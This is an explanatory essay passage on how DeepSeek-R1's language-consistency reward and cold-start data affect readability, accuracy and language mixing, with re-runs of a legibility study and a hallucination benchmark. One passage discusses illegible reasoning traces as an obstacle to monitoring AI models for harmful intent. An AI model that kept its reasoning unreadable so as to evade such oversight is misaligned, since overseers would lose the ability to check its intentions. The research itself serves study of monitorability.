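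In programming, by contrast, Dev1 beat R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench and Codeforces before it had any RL of its own. Better formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because R1-Zero already solved 98% of LiveCodeBench's easy problems and would have failed many of them if its code had been hard to extract. Dev1's advantage was on medium problems (73% solved, against R1-Zero's 59%) and hard ones (23% against 17%). The competition problems that DeepSeek-AI collected for the cold start may have helped.

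RL restored most of the model's lost skill at mathematics. From Dev1 to Dev2, the AIME score rose by 15 points and CNMO by about 16, while IF-Eval barely changed. Dev3 then improved on all three despite starting again from V3-Base, so the 800,000 samples evidently transferred Dev2's skill at mathematics. The last round of RL brought the largest gains on open-ended requests, raising the AlpacaEval score from 62.1 to 87.6.

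R1 finished above R1-Zero on 15 of the 21 measures, but it gained only 1.9 points on AIME and remained 9.3 points behind on CNMO and 4.3 behind on GPQA. DeepSeek-AI marked R1-Zero's scores on CNMO and GPQA as statistically significant. The evidence that R1 combines readable reasoning with better mathematics is therefore weaker than it seemed when DeepSeek-AI reported R1-Zero's AIME score as 71.0%.

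SFT also seems to have made the model worse at recalling knowledge. SimpleQA and C-Eval scores fell after each supervised round and rose again after each round of RL.

### Why the table cannot isolate the effect of readability

None of the 21 measures assesses whether a person can follow a trace or whether it stays in one language. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard come closest to measuring how much people would like a response, but their judge, a version of GPT-4, is given only the final summary. R1-Zero's summaries gave only the answer, so Dev1's better scores may reflect V3's written-out solutions rather than clearer reasoning. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows instructions about the format of a response, and a model could improve at that while its traces remained hard to read.

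Dev1's lower mathematics scores can't be attributed to readability either, because Dev1 and R1-Zero differ in nearly everything except their base model. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero by trial and error and Dev1 by imitation, and it trained Dev1 far less. The cold-start data also changed several features of the writing at once, including its language, its use of "I", its order and its closing summary.

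R1's later training stages also differed from R1-Zero's. R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per answer late in its training, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* gives a limit of 32,768 for R1's first RL stage, which may matter on the hardest problems. R1's training also used less than half as much computing as R1-Zero's. The lower limit, the smaller amount of computing and the language-consistency reward could each have contributed to the gap on CNMO. DeepSeek-AI's explanation for the C-SimpleQA result is unrelated to readability. It said safety training had made R1 refuse some questions, and that the model could have scored above 70% without it.

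DeepSeek-AI's table has no pair of models that isolates the effect of editing R1-Zero's traces. A controlled test would fine-tune one copy of V3-Base on R1-Zero's correct traces as written and another on the edited versions, using the same problems, and then put both through the same RL. If the model trained on raw traces solved more problems, the difference would show how much the editing reduced performance.

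## The language-consistency reward: the second correction in DeepSeek-R1

The cold-start data did not keep the model to one language during reinforcement learning (RL), so DeepSeek-AI gave each reasoning trace extra reward for staying in the target language. It tested this correction more directly than it had tested the cold-start data, by training a small model with and without the reward. The reward prevented language mixing but slightly worsened the model's programming performance. In experiments by other researchers, keeping a model to one language has raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it by as much as 11 percentage points in others, depending largely on how well the model reasons in that language.

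### The formula

*DeepSeek-R1* defines the reward as a simple fraction:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of target-language words in the trace}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

The target language is presumably that of the question. A 200-word trace with 160 words in the target language earns 0.8. DeepSeek-AI added this directly to the rest of the reward in R1's first RL stage, for reasoning problems and other data alike, and included it again in the second:

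$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reasoning}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{general}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{language}}$$

For reasoning problems, the rest of the reward was the same as R1-Zero's, with credit for a correct answer and for the "think" tags. For general requests, a neural network scored helpfulness from the final summary alone, because DeepSeek-AI wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A separate network scored safety from the whole response. Outside the safety data, the language reward was therefore the only one that depended on the wording of the reasoning.

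On reasoning problems, a correct answer and perfect language consistency appear to be worth one point each. A correct trace written entirely in the wrong language would then tie with an incorrect trace written entirely in the right one. In every other case, a correct trace would earn more than an incorrect one.

### How it changes the advantages

Consider again the four answers to a Chinese question, where one of the three right answers slips into English. Suppose that its trace is 80% Chinese and the other three are entirely Chinese. The rewards rise from 2, 2, 2 and 1 to 3, 3, 2.8 and 2, with a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.412:

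$$A_1=A_2=\frac{3-2.7}{0.412}\approx +0.73,\qquad A_3=\frac{2.8-2.7}{0.412}\approx +0.24,\qquad A_4=\frac{2-2.7}{0.412}\approx -1.70$$

Training still makes the mixed response more likely, but less so than the two clean ones. If less than about two-thirds of its trace were in Chinese, its advantage would be negative even with a correct answer.

The effect depends heavily on how the other answers turn out:

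| Mixed answer (80% Chinese) | Other three answers (all Chinese) | Mixed answer's advantage without the language reward | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Two right, one wrong | +0.58 | +0.24 |
| Right | All right | 0 | −1.73 |
| Wrong | All wrong | 0 | −1.73 |
| Right | All wrong | +1.73 | +1.73 |

When all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, their rewards differ only because of language consistency. The model previously learned nothing from such questions, but now it learns to avoid the mixed answer. The amount of mixing makes no difference here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A trace that is 99% Chinese gets the same advantage, −1.73, as one that is 20% Chinese. In the groups of 16 that DeepSeek-AI used, a single mixed trace would get −3.87.

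The language reward changes nothing when the only correct answer mixes languages. It therefore acts most strongly on questions the model always solves or always fails, and least on those it solves only by mixing. This is fairly sensible, since it mostly discourages mixing that isn't needed to reach the answer.

*LANG* (2026), a method for training models to reason in the user's language, uses a stricter rule. An answer earns 1 if its language, format and final answer are all right, and 0 otherwise. If the only correct answer in a group fails the language check, every reward in the group is 0 and the model learns nothing from having solved the problem. DeepSeek instead adds the language reward to the accuracy reward, which lets the model learn from such an answer but tolerates some language mixing.

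### What the formula leaves out

The fraction measures only language mixing, which is one cause of unreadable reasoning. The trace "20, 120, minus 18, ok" scores 1 in reply to an English question, although few readers could follow it. A one-word trace can also score 1, because the fraction doesn't depend on length.

The formula also doesn't depend on how often the language changes. A trace with a single English passage at the end can earn the same reward as one with an English word in every sentence. In the test by Li and colleagues, R1 wrote a smaller share of its tokens in the wrong language than R1-Zero but switched languages more often. The formula may help explain this result, although the rest of R1's training also differed.

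The reward depends on how a program counts words, and DeepSeek-AI gives the formula without rules for counting them. For example, a trace might answer an English question with "10 times 6 is 60, 七乘六等于四十二". Chinese has no spaces between words, so the program must decide where each one ends. If it ignores digits and counts every Chinese character as a word, 2 of the 10 words are English and the reward is 0.2. If it groups the characters into five words, the reward is 0.29. If it also counts the three numbers as English, the reward is 0.5.

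Names and technical terms cause similar trouble. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* removes formulas and symbols, then sorts the remaining words by script. By that count, a small Llama model solving competition mathematics in Chinese wrote about 19% of its words in English after RL training, almost the same share as before. Much of that English came from headings such as "Step 1" and names such as that of the computer scientist Dijkstra. A Chinese reader would hardly object to either. But if the other answers are equally correct and entirely in Chinese, GRPO could penalize a trace that mentions Dijkstra as heavily as one that switches to English for a page.

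### DeepSeek's own test

DeepSeek-AI tested the language reward by running RL with and without it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model with about one-hundredth of R1's parameters. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, this model used the same cold-start data as R1 and also mixed languages during RL.

Language consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the reward but remained stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably on a mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek-AI plotted these results as curves and described the loss only as "slight". It accepted the loss because people prefer traces they can read.

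The deterioration without the reward shows that a model can lose a habit it learned from supervised examples when later training stops rewarding it. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reports an outside experiment that supports this. A distilled Qwen model from the R1 family received further RL on arithmetic problems in Korean, with no language reward, and the Korean share of its traces fell steeply.

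The evidence that the reward lowers performance is weaker, since it comes from one small model and two benchmarks. DeepSeek-AI did not explain why coding scores fell and mathematics scores did not. One possibility is that code and variable names look like English, so a Chinese trace loses reward when it quotes them. The drop in coding scores may also have been noise.

Other researchers have cited this test as though DeepSeek-AI had run it on R1. Li and colleagues wrote that discouraging language mixing in R1 had reduced its accuracy, and offered this as a reason to suspect that mixing helps. In *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) similarly wrote that R1's readability came at the expense of some benchmark performance. DeepSeek-AI has not published results for a full-sized R1 trained without the reward, so the reward's effect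 on R1's performance is unknown.

Besides the reward, a lower sampling temperature may have helped make R1's language consistent. DeepSeek-AI reduced the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the second RL stage because higher temperatures had produced incoherent text. In the Ukrainian experiment described earlier, a smaller reduction was enough to keep most of the reasoning in Ukrainian without a language reward.

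R1 still mixed languages. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, gave it knights-and-knaves logic puzzles in six languages. They identified the language of each line of reasoning and calculated the entropy of the mixture, which is 0 when every line is in the same language and rises as the lines are spread more evenly across languages. R1's entropy was 0.02 for English puzzles and 0.08 for Chinese ones, but 0.22 for Hindi and 0.48 for French. DeepSeek-AI's training questions seem to have been mainly in English and Chinese, so the reward probably rarely corrected mixing on French ones.

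However, R1's low entropy of 0.01 for Japanese doesn't show that it reasoned in Japanese, because a model that answered every Japanese puzzle by reasoning in English would score 0. Wang and colleagues also found that mixing generally increased as they added characters to the puzzles. The arithmetic above would predict this for R1, since the language reward has the least effect when few answers are right. But the same trend appeared in most of the 12 models they tested, so R1's reward is unlikely to be the main reason.

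### Experiments that block other languages

A researcher can test whether language mixing helps a finished model by blocking one language while the model writes. At each step, the program sets the probability of every token in that language to zero, so the model must choose another token. This requires no training, and the researcher can compare the same model on the same problems with and without the block.

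Li and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched languages on 77% of Chinese problems when unrestricted. Restricting it to Chinese reduced its accuracy on the Chinese version of MATH-500 by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017), but improved its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance examination. The researchers thought the model had probably seen most such problems in Chinese and reasoned about them better in that language, but switched to English anyway.

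They then tried to separate useful switches from harmful ones. They generated answers with and without a switch at a given point, and labeled the switch beneficial if only the answer with it was correct, or harmful if only the answer without it was. They trained a small neural network to predict the label from QwQ's internal activity. Using its predictions to choose which switches to block or force raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao questions. These gains are modest and uncertain, since they are averages over five random splits of the data, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points. On the Gaokao questions, two-thirds of the interventions favored English, so the network was not simply keeping QwQ in its better language.

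Li and colleagues concluded that mixing is a deliberate strategy, but their results support only the narrower claim that some switches change whether the answer is right. They also acknowledged that blocking tokens may itself do damage. When a model's most likely token is blocked, it has to continue with a less likely one, and its training didn't prepare it for that, but R1 could adapt to its language reward over thousands of training steps.

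Wang and colleagues found no such loss for Chinese. They restricted three distilled R1 models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, to particular scripts while the models reasoned through the knights-and-knaves puzzles, but left the final answer unrestricted. For puzzles in English, French and Chinese, reasoning in the puzzle's own script was about as accurate as reasoning without restriction, while forcing the wrong script, such as Chinese characters for an English puzzle, lowered accuracy. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the puzzle's own script gave the worst results. Forcing the models to use the Latin alphabet on Hindi puzzles raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms.

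The two Chinese results conflict, but the experiments differ in both task and model. QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages freely, whereas the distilled R1 models had learned from traces that DeepSeek-AI had filtered to remove mixed languages. The distilled models may therefore have relied less on mixing before Wang and colleagues restricted them to Chinese.

On the Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, the benefit apparently came from reasoning in a language the model knew well, not from mixing itself, since allowing both Latin and Chinese characters did no better than allowing only one of them. Mixed traces may often be a partial move toward a language the model knows well.

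By contrast, a third experiment, by Xie and colleagues, found that responses without language mixing were more accurate on logic puzzles, as Wang and colleagues note. Li and colleagues discounted this result because the experiment used a smaller model and only one kind of puzzle. Such a comparison can also mislead if models mix languages more on harder puzzles, because the mixed responses would then be less accurate even if mixing did no harm.

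### Experiments that train for one language

Experiments with a language reward during RL are closer to what DeepSeek-AI did. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* tested almost the same reward, the share of words in the target language, but at half the weight. It used the small Llama model that had switched from Ukrainian to English when trained only for correct answers. With the language reward, about 82% of the model's words were Ukrainian. Its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 62.5%, compared with 70.9% without the language reward, so the reward roughly halved the improvement from RL.

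Two alternatives gave similar results. A fixed bonus for traces at least half in Ukrainian led to 62.1% accuracy, and discarding mostly English answers during training led to 63.8%. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from reasoning in Ukrainian rather than from the details of the formula. The loss was much smaller when there was less language switching to prevent. For a Qwen model trained on Korean arithmetic, the reward raised the Korean share of its words on a general-knowledge test from 72% to 75% and lowered its accuracy by only half a point.

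Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R3S*, compared RL that rewarded only correct answers with RL that added a bonus of 0.1 for output in the target language. They tested three small models on competition mathematics in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their main method had the model try each problem in several languages during training and rewarded only correctness and format. A second version also rewarded reasoning in the language the prompt specified. They tested both versions on school arithmetic in 11 languages.

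Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without a language reward, then with one. The last column is a share of words for the Llama model and a share of responses for the others.

| Model | Test | Accuracy (%) | In the question's language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic in Ukrainian | 70.9 → 62.5 | 0.3 → 81.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Competition mathematics, 5 languages | 41.9 → 32.0 | 1.3 → 81.0 |
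| Qwen3-1.7B | Same | 48.1 → 36.7 | 0.0 → 99.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Same | 63.0 → 55.6 | 0.0 → 99.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, free to choose its language | Arithmetic, 11 languages | 75.9 → 74.4 | 9.6 → 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, told which language to use | Same | 75.9 → 66.0 | 9.6 → 99.1 |

Wherever the reward brought nearly all the reasoning into the question's language, accuracy fell by 7 to 11 points. These losses are far larger than the slight one DeepSeek-AI reported, but the models reason poorly in most of the languages involved. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, accuracy with the language instruction fell from 42.8% to 12.8% in Telugu and from 84.8% to 76.0% in Chinese. It also fell from 94.0% to 87.6% in English, although the model already reasoned in English on those questions, so something other than the change of language must account for part of the loss. Wu and colleagues also changed the training prompts,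 and called this part of their work preliminary.

The size of the bonus matters too. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to reason in the question's language for four languages but not for Korean. Its accuracy on Korean questions was 38.9%, close to the 39.7% it reached without the bonus, but it reasoned in Korean for none of its correct answers. A bonus of 0.1 was apparently too small to outweigh the advantage of reasoning in another language. DeepSeek's reward was up to ten times as large, which would make this failure less likely.

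Better training can recover much of the loss. Liu and colleagues had the models translate English problems into the other languages, then practice on translations they could already solve when reasoning in English. If every attempt in the target language failed, the model received the opening of one of its own correct English solutions as a hint. Qwen3-4B then reached 63.7% while reasoning almost entirely in the question's language, slightly above the 63.0% it had reached with RL for correctness alone. This suggests that much of the loss comes from too little practice in the weaker language, though it doesn't show that consistency comes without a trade-off, because the training was more elaborate than either of the simpler methods.

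None of these experiments reproduces R1's conditions. DeepSeek-AI was mainly trying to separate English from Chinese, and V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of both. A model that can reason well in either language should lose less performance by keeping to one, which fits the small loss in DeepSeek's own test. The strongest evidence for a larger loss is QwQ's 5.6-point drop on Chinese mathematics, but that came from blocking tokens in a model that had not been trained to work without them.

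### Changing the language without a reward

A developer could also let the model reason in any language and translate the trace afterward. Mercer and colleagues asked whether this would improve performance without making the model less usable. They also noted that being able to inspect a trace builds users' confidence and helps explain the answer. A translation would preserve these benefits only if it were faithful.

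Wu and colleagues also tested a method that needs no language reward: they began the model's response with a word in the user's language, such as "Okay," for English or "D'accord," for French. The model they had trained without a language reward then continued in that language 99.1% of the time, and its accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 74.3%. In all 11 languages, however, the consistency figures match those for the version trained with a language reward, so one set may be a copying error. If the result holds, a model can learn to reason mostly in English and still use much of that skill in other languages. But R1-Zero also switched languages partway through a trace, and an opening word in Chinese would not necessarily prevent a change to English a thousand tokens later.

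## Outside tests of how readable R1's reasoning is

The best-known outside test of R1's readability found its reasoning almost as hard to follow as R1-Zero's. When another researcher repeated the test using R1 hosted by a different company, the gibberish disappeared, and the original author accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on R1-Zero, so there is still no reliable comparison of the two models. There is clearer evidence that the smaller models distilled from R1 often don't reason in the language a user asks for when it is neither English nor Chinese, and that the full-sized R1 has the same problem in at least French.

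### The original study

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) graded the traces of 14 models on questions from GPQA Diamond, the test of doctoral-level science that DeepSeek-AI had also used. Jose removed the answer choices to make the questions harder, so a model had to work out the product of a chemical reaction, for example, without a list to pick from. For R1, he generated three traces for each of the first 100 questions.

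OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each trace for legibility, with higher scores for less legible text. GPT-4o described traces that scored 5 as "moderately legible". Those that scored 7 or more included gibberish, such as "different fates takeoffwhetherdenumg products, thus answer a 2".

R1-Zero's mean score was 4.59 and R1's was 4.30. Taken at face value, the scores mean DeepSeek's corrections barely improved legibility, since the 0.29 difference is only about a seventh of the standard deviation of R1's scores. R1 even did worse than its own distilled models, which averaged about 3.3, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which averaged 3.78.

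Jose reported that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their traces, but their final answers were perfectly coherent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more legible traces. Legibility got worse on harder questions, and larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way. The illegible traces worried him because researchers hope to detect harmful intentions by monitoring traces, which they can't do if the traces are unreadable.

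He also tested whether the illegible text was useful by cutting traces off at a legibility threshold and having the model answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%. According to *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a later post on the discussion site LessWrong, the model in this test was QwQ, so the result is not direct evidence about R1. Cutting a trace also removes any readable work after the cut, so the drop in accuracy does not by itself show that the illegible text was helping.

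### The re-run

The blogger nostalgebraist had used R1 extensively and usually found its traces fluent, even when long. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), also posted on LessWrong, nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment with Jose's code and settings but a different host.

Jose had reached R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that run models. All of his R1 requests had gone to one company, Targon, which no longer offered the model by the time of the re-run. nostalgebraist first tried the two remaining hosts, Azure and Novita. Azure often returned empty answers, apparently because R1 ran out of room while it was still reasoning, so the final run used only Novita:

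| Measure | Targon (original) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean legibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Only three of the Novita traces scored 5, and none scored higher. Jose's paper reports a larger share of highly illegible traces for Targon, 29.4%, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce it from the saved data. The two hosts differ greatly with either figure.

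The scores alone don't show which company was running R1 properly, but the accuracy of the answers helps, because a badly run model should also solve fewer problems. The rise in fully correct answers is only about one standard error, with roughly 300 answers per host, so it could easily be chance. The fall in wrong answers, from 40.3% to 28.8%, is about three standard errors if the answers are independent, so it is much less likely to be chance.

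Wrong answers were especially common after gibberish. Of the 60 Targon traces that scored 7 or more, 42 ended in a wrong answer. Hard questions might have caused both the gibberish and the mistakes, so nostalgebraist also compared the hosts on the same questions. On questions where Targon's three traces averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, against 48% of Novita's. Novita's overall error rate was only 28.8%, so these questions were harder than most, but their difficulty can't explain the 30-point gap between the hosts.

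### How a host can produce gibberish

Anyone can download R1's weights, but a host also needs software to generate text with them. The software loads the weights, often after rounding them to save memory, then repeatedly computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. An error in any of these steps can make unsuitable tokens more likely. nostalgebraist calls the result "token soup", a mixture of unrelated words and fragments that looks almost randomly chosen from the model's whole vocabulary.

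The sampling temperature shows how sensitive this process can be. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that one suitable token has a probability of 99% and 10,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 1% equally. The chance of picking an unsuitable token is then:

| Temperature | Chance of an unsuitable token |
|---|---|
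| 0.7 | About 1 in 37,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 1.5 | About 1 in 2 |

The damage can also build up because the model continues from whatever is already in the trace, and a stray word makes the next word harder to predict.

Nobody has established what went wrong at Targon. Both runs requested the same settings, so temperature would explain the difference only if Targon failed to apply the requested value. Rounding is also an unlikely explanation, because nostalgebraist found that Targon and Novita both seemed to use the same 8-bit format. That finding conflicts with Jose's recollection that the hosts with legible traces were the ones offering rounded versions of R1, which would suggest that the gibberish came from the intact model.

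This explanation accounts less well for the coherent final answers that Jose reported, because nostalgebraist had seen token soup in answers as well as in reasoning. The answers may have been coherent because they are much shorter than traces, which gives an occasional fault fewer chances to appear.

DeepSeek no longer offers R1 on its own service, where the name `deepseek-reasoner` now refers to newer models. That service presumably ran R1 as intended, so sending it the same questions would have settled the matter. A researcher could still download the weights and check that the copy reproduces DeepSeek's published benchmark scores before grading its traces. Running a model with 671 billion parameters would be expensive, but the results would be better evidence than another comparison between hosts.

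### Jose's reply

In a comment on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose called the argument about faulty hosting "pretty convincing" and accepted that his paper did not adequately support some of its claims. He said he should have tested R1's abilities on several hosts instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He had also heard that GPT-4o scored some legible but hard-to-follow traces too harshly, though he thought this was a smaller problem.

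He still defended part of the paper, arguing that the wrong answers were not strong evidence that illegible reasoning is useless, because it could help a model and still be worse than legible reasoning. In another of his experiments, with 100 answers to each of 100 questions, legibility and accuracy had been only very weakly correlated overall. He also thought the results for Qwen models such as QwQ depended less on the host, but he was not confident.

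nostalgebraist agreed with the first point and explained that the claim had been narrower: R1 did worse with gibberish than it could have done with legible reasoning. The re-run did not test whether R1 would have done even worse by stopping when the gibberish began. For DeepSeek's correction, the narrower claim is the important one. If legible traces lead to at least as many right answers, making R1 readable need not have cost it any accuracy on these questions.

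### What the legibility score measures

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports a re-run of Jose's code on R1 that found no garbled text. Both re-runs used Novita, so they show only that the result is repeatable on that host. The evidence that Targon was the faulty host still comes mainly from the comparison of answers.

The worst trace in this second re-run scored 5. In it, R1 works through a four-step chemical synthesis and repeatedly revises its answer about how the atoms are arranged in space, at one point writing "I'm going to give up on absolute configuration." A chemist would find the trace tedious but could follow it, so GPT-4o had apparently penalized indecision rather than gibberish.

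When GPT-4o graded the original R1 traces again for the post, it gave them much the same scores, so a change in the grader can't explain the improvement. But other models' scores for QwQ's traces differed considerably from GPT-4o's. New QwQ traces were at least as illegible as the original ones, which suggests that not all of Jose's findings came from faulty hosting.

QwQ often switches into Chinese. GPT-4o-mini translated a random sample of the non-English passages and rated almost all of them coherent in context. Even so, traces with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high illegibility score. Traces with many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", also tended to score worse, while repetition seemed to make no difference.

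The score therefore combines language mixing with unreadable reasoning. If a later model scored better than R1-Zero, it might only have switched languages less often. A grader that lowers scores for doubt markers could also penalize R1 for the conversational style of its cold-start data.

Neither re-run included R1-Zero. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* notes that no company offers it through an online service any more, so researchers would have to run the full model themselves. R1-Zero's original 4.59 and R1's new 2.28 don't show that DeepSeek halved the problem, because the same kind of hosting fault may have inflated R1-Zero's score. ARC Prize reported little or no incoherence in R1-Zero, which is a reason to suspect this, although its puzzles were quite different from GPQA's questions.

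### Whether weaker models can use R1's traces

Researchers can also judge a trace by whether it helps a weaker model solve the problem, without asking a grader for an opinion. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested 84,396 traces this way from 12 models, including R1 and its 32-billion-parameter distilled version. The problems covered competition mathematics, GPQA science, and logic questions from the American law school admission test.

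They gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, the beginning of a trace and had them finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer portions, using only traces that had led to a right answer. The main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy across all the portions:

$$\text{FOTU}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mu(x)$$

*X* is the set of portions tested, from 2% to 100% of the trace, and *μ(x)* is the small models' accuracy after seeing the first *x* percent. A trace scores well if its early steps are already useful. For example, if the small models were right 20% of the time after a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 60% after three-quarters and 80% after all of it, the score would be 50%.

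Second-order transfer utility measures how evenly the help is spread. It uses *h(x)*, the share of traces for which a small model first gets the right answer at point *x*:

$$\text{SOTU}=\frac{-\sum_{x\in X}h(x)\log h(x)}{\log|X|}$$

This is 0 if the breakthrough always comes at the same point, such as the last step, and 1 if it is equally likely to come at any point. The table gives each model's accuracy and its rank among the 12, where 1 is best. Shorter and less repetitive traces rank higher.

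| Model | Accuracy | Length | Repetition | Backtracking | First-order transfer | Second-order transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 70% | 11 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 5 |

R1's traces are long and help weaker models in bursts, but those models benefit more from them than from most other models' traces. Length explains part of this, since longer traces generally helped more, but the overall ranking stayed fairly similar after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length.

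The distilled model ranks only tenth on first-order transfer, despite being nearly as accurate as R1. It evidently learned to solve the problems without learning to write traces as useful to weaker models as R1's. This is nearly the reverse of Jose's ranking, in which the distilled models were more legible than R1. The hosting fault may explain some of the conflict, but the two studies also measure different things, since a short trace that skips steps can be easy to read without helping a model that needs those steps.

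Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether a trace was correct. They scored the judgments with F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that were wrong with the share of wrong traces that were flagged, and is 1 for a perfect checker. On R1's mathematics traces, F1 was 0.90 when the researchers had planted an error and 0.85 when R1 had made its own. For GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate model with terser traces, F1 fell from 0.83 on planted errors to 0.47 on the model's own. On GPQA, a trace's usefulness did not predict how well the weak models could check it once the researchers accounted for length. They attributed this to the weak models' lack of scientific knowledge, which a clearly written trace would not fully make up for.

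These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that R1 produces gibberish in a fifth of its traces. But the transfer test used only problems that all the large models had solved, which are probably easier than Jose's questions. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test R1-Zero, so their rankings don't show whether DeepSeek's corrections made the traces more useful. They also didn't test human readers, who may lose patience with 4,000 tokens of reasoning that a small model can use.

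### Questions in other languages

DeepSeek-AI acknowledged in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had optimized the model for Chinese and English, and that R1 might reason and answer in English when a user wrote in another language. These users may be unable to read the reasoning even when it is coherent.

In *PolyMath*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the full-sized R1 and seven other reasoning models on 500 mathematics problems in 18 languages, with translations that language experts had corrected. As a group, the reasoning models were poor at keeping to the question's language, particularly in their reasoning. Forcing them to think in English generally improved their scores, while forcing them to use the question's language typically lowered them.

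Models without reasoning training, including DeepSeek-V3, typically kept to the language of the question. V3 and R1 share a base model, so R1's later training is the more likely source of any language mismatch.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, told R1's distilled models which of 11 languages to think in. When the models didn't comply, the researchers began the trace with "By request, I will start thinking in" and the language's name, all translated into that language. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result with the instruction alone, then with the added opening.

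| Distilled model | Test | Reasoning in the requested language (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | School arithmetic | 79.3 → 93.9 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
| 7B | AIME mathematics | 48.5 → 90.7 | 17.4 → 8.3 |
| 7B | GPQA science | 44.4 → 88.1 | 25.5 → 19.2 |
| 32B | School arithmetic | 94.0 → 98.8 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| 32B | AIME mathematics | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 |
| 32B | GPQA science | 42.3 → 96.6 | 40.3 → 33.4 |

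The larger model almost always followed the instruction on easy arithmetic but failed to follow it more than half the time on harder problems. A user who tried only simple questions would therefore overestimate how well it keeps to a language. The added opening solved most of the language problem, but it reduced the larger model's accuracy on AIME by a third.

The failures also varied from one language to another. When AIME questions and the instruction were in the same language, the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned in Russian 99.8% of the time and in German 96.4%. For French, it reasoned in English 96.7% of the time. For Japanese, it reasoned in Chinese 80.2% of the time and in Japanese 8.8%. Qi and colleagues report in a footnote that the full-sized R1 also reasoned in English when told to reason in French, so this failure is not confined to the distilled models.

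Other developers' models have similar problems. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning kept to the question's language when the question was in English or Chinese, but that for several other languages its final answers were often not in the question's language.

Qi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter distilled model further on worked mathematics solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. As few as 100 examples per language made it more likely to reason in the language requested, but its answers became less accurate.

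## Hallucination in the first release of R1

DeepSeek trained R1 to correct language mixing and unreadable reasoning, but the new model was prone to hallucination. In early 2025, Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported that 14.3% of R1's summaries contained statements unsupported by the source text, compared with 3.9% of V3's. Many of these statements were true, and R1 beat V3 on short factual questions. Reinforcement learning (RL) may have caused the higher rate, but R1 and V3 were also trained on different supervised examples, so comparing them can't show whether RL was responsible.

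### How Vectara's test works

Vectara sells software that answers questions from a customer's own documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Its *Hallucination Leaderboard* ranks models by how often their summaries depart from the source. Vectara asks each model to summarize 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, using only the text provided. Some models refuse some of the documents, so Vectara calculates the rates from the 831 that every model summarized. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of the articles have fewer than about 217 words.

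A classifier called HHEM-2.1 then compares each summary with its source and scores it from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported). Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. R1's rate of 14.3% represents about 119 summaries, and V3's 3.9% about 32. Each summary counts only once, so one with a single unsupported word can count as much as one with five invented facts.

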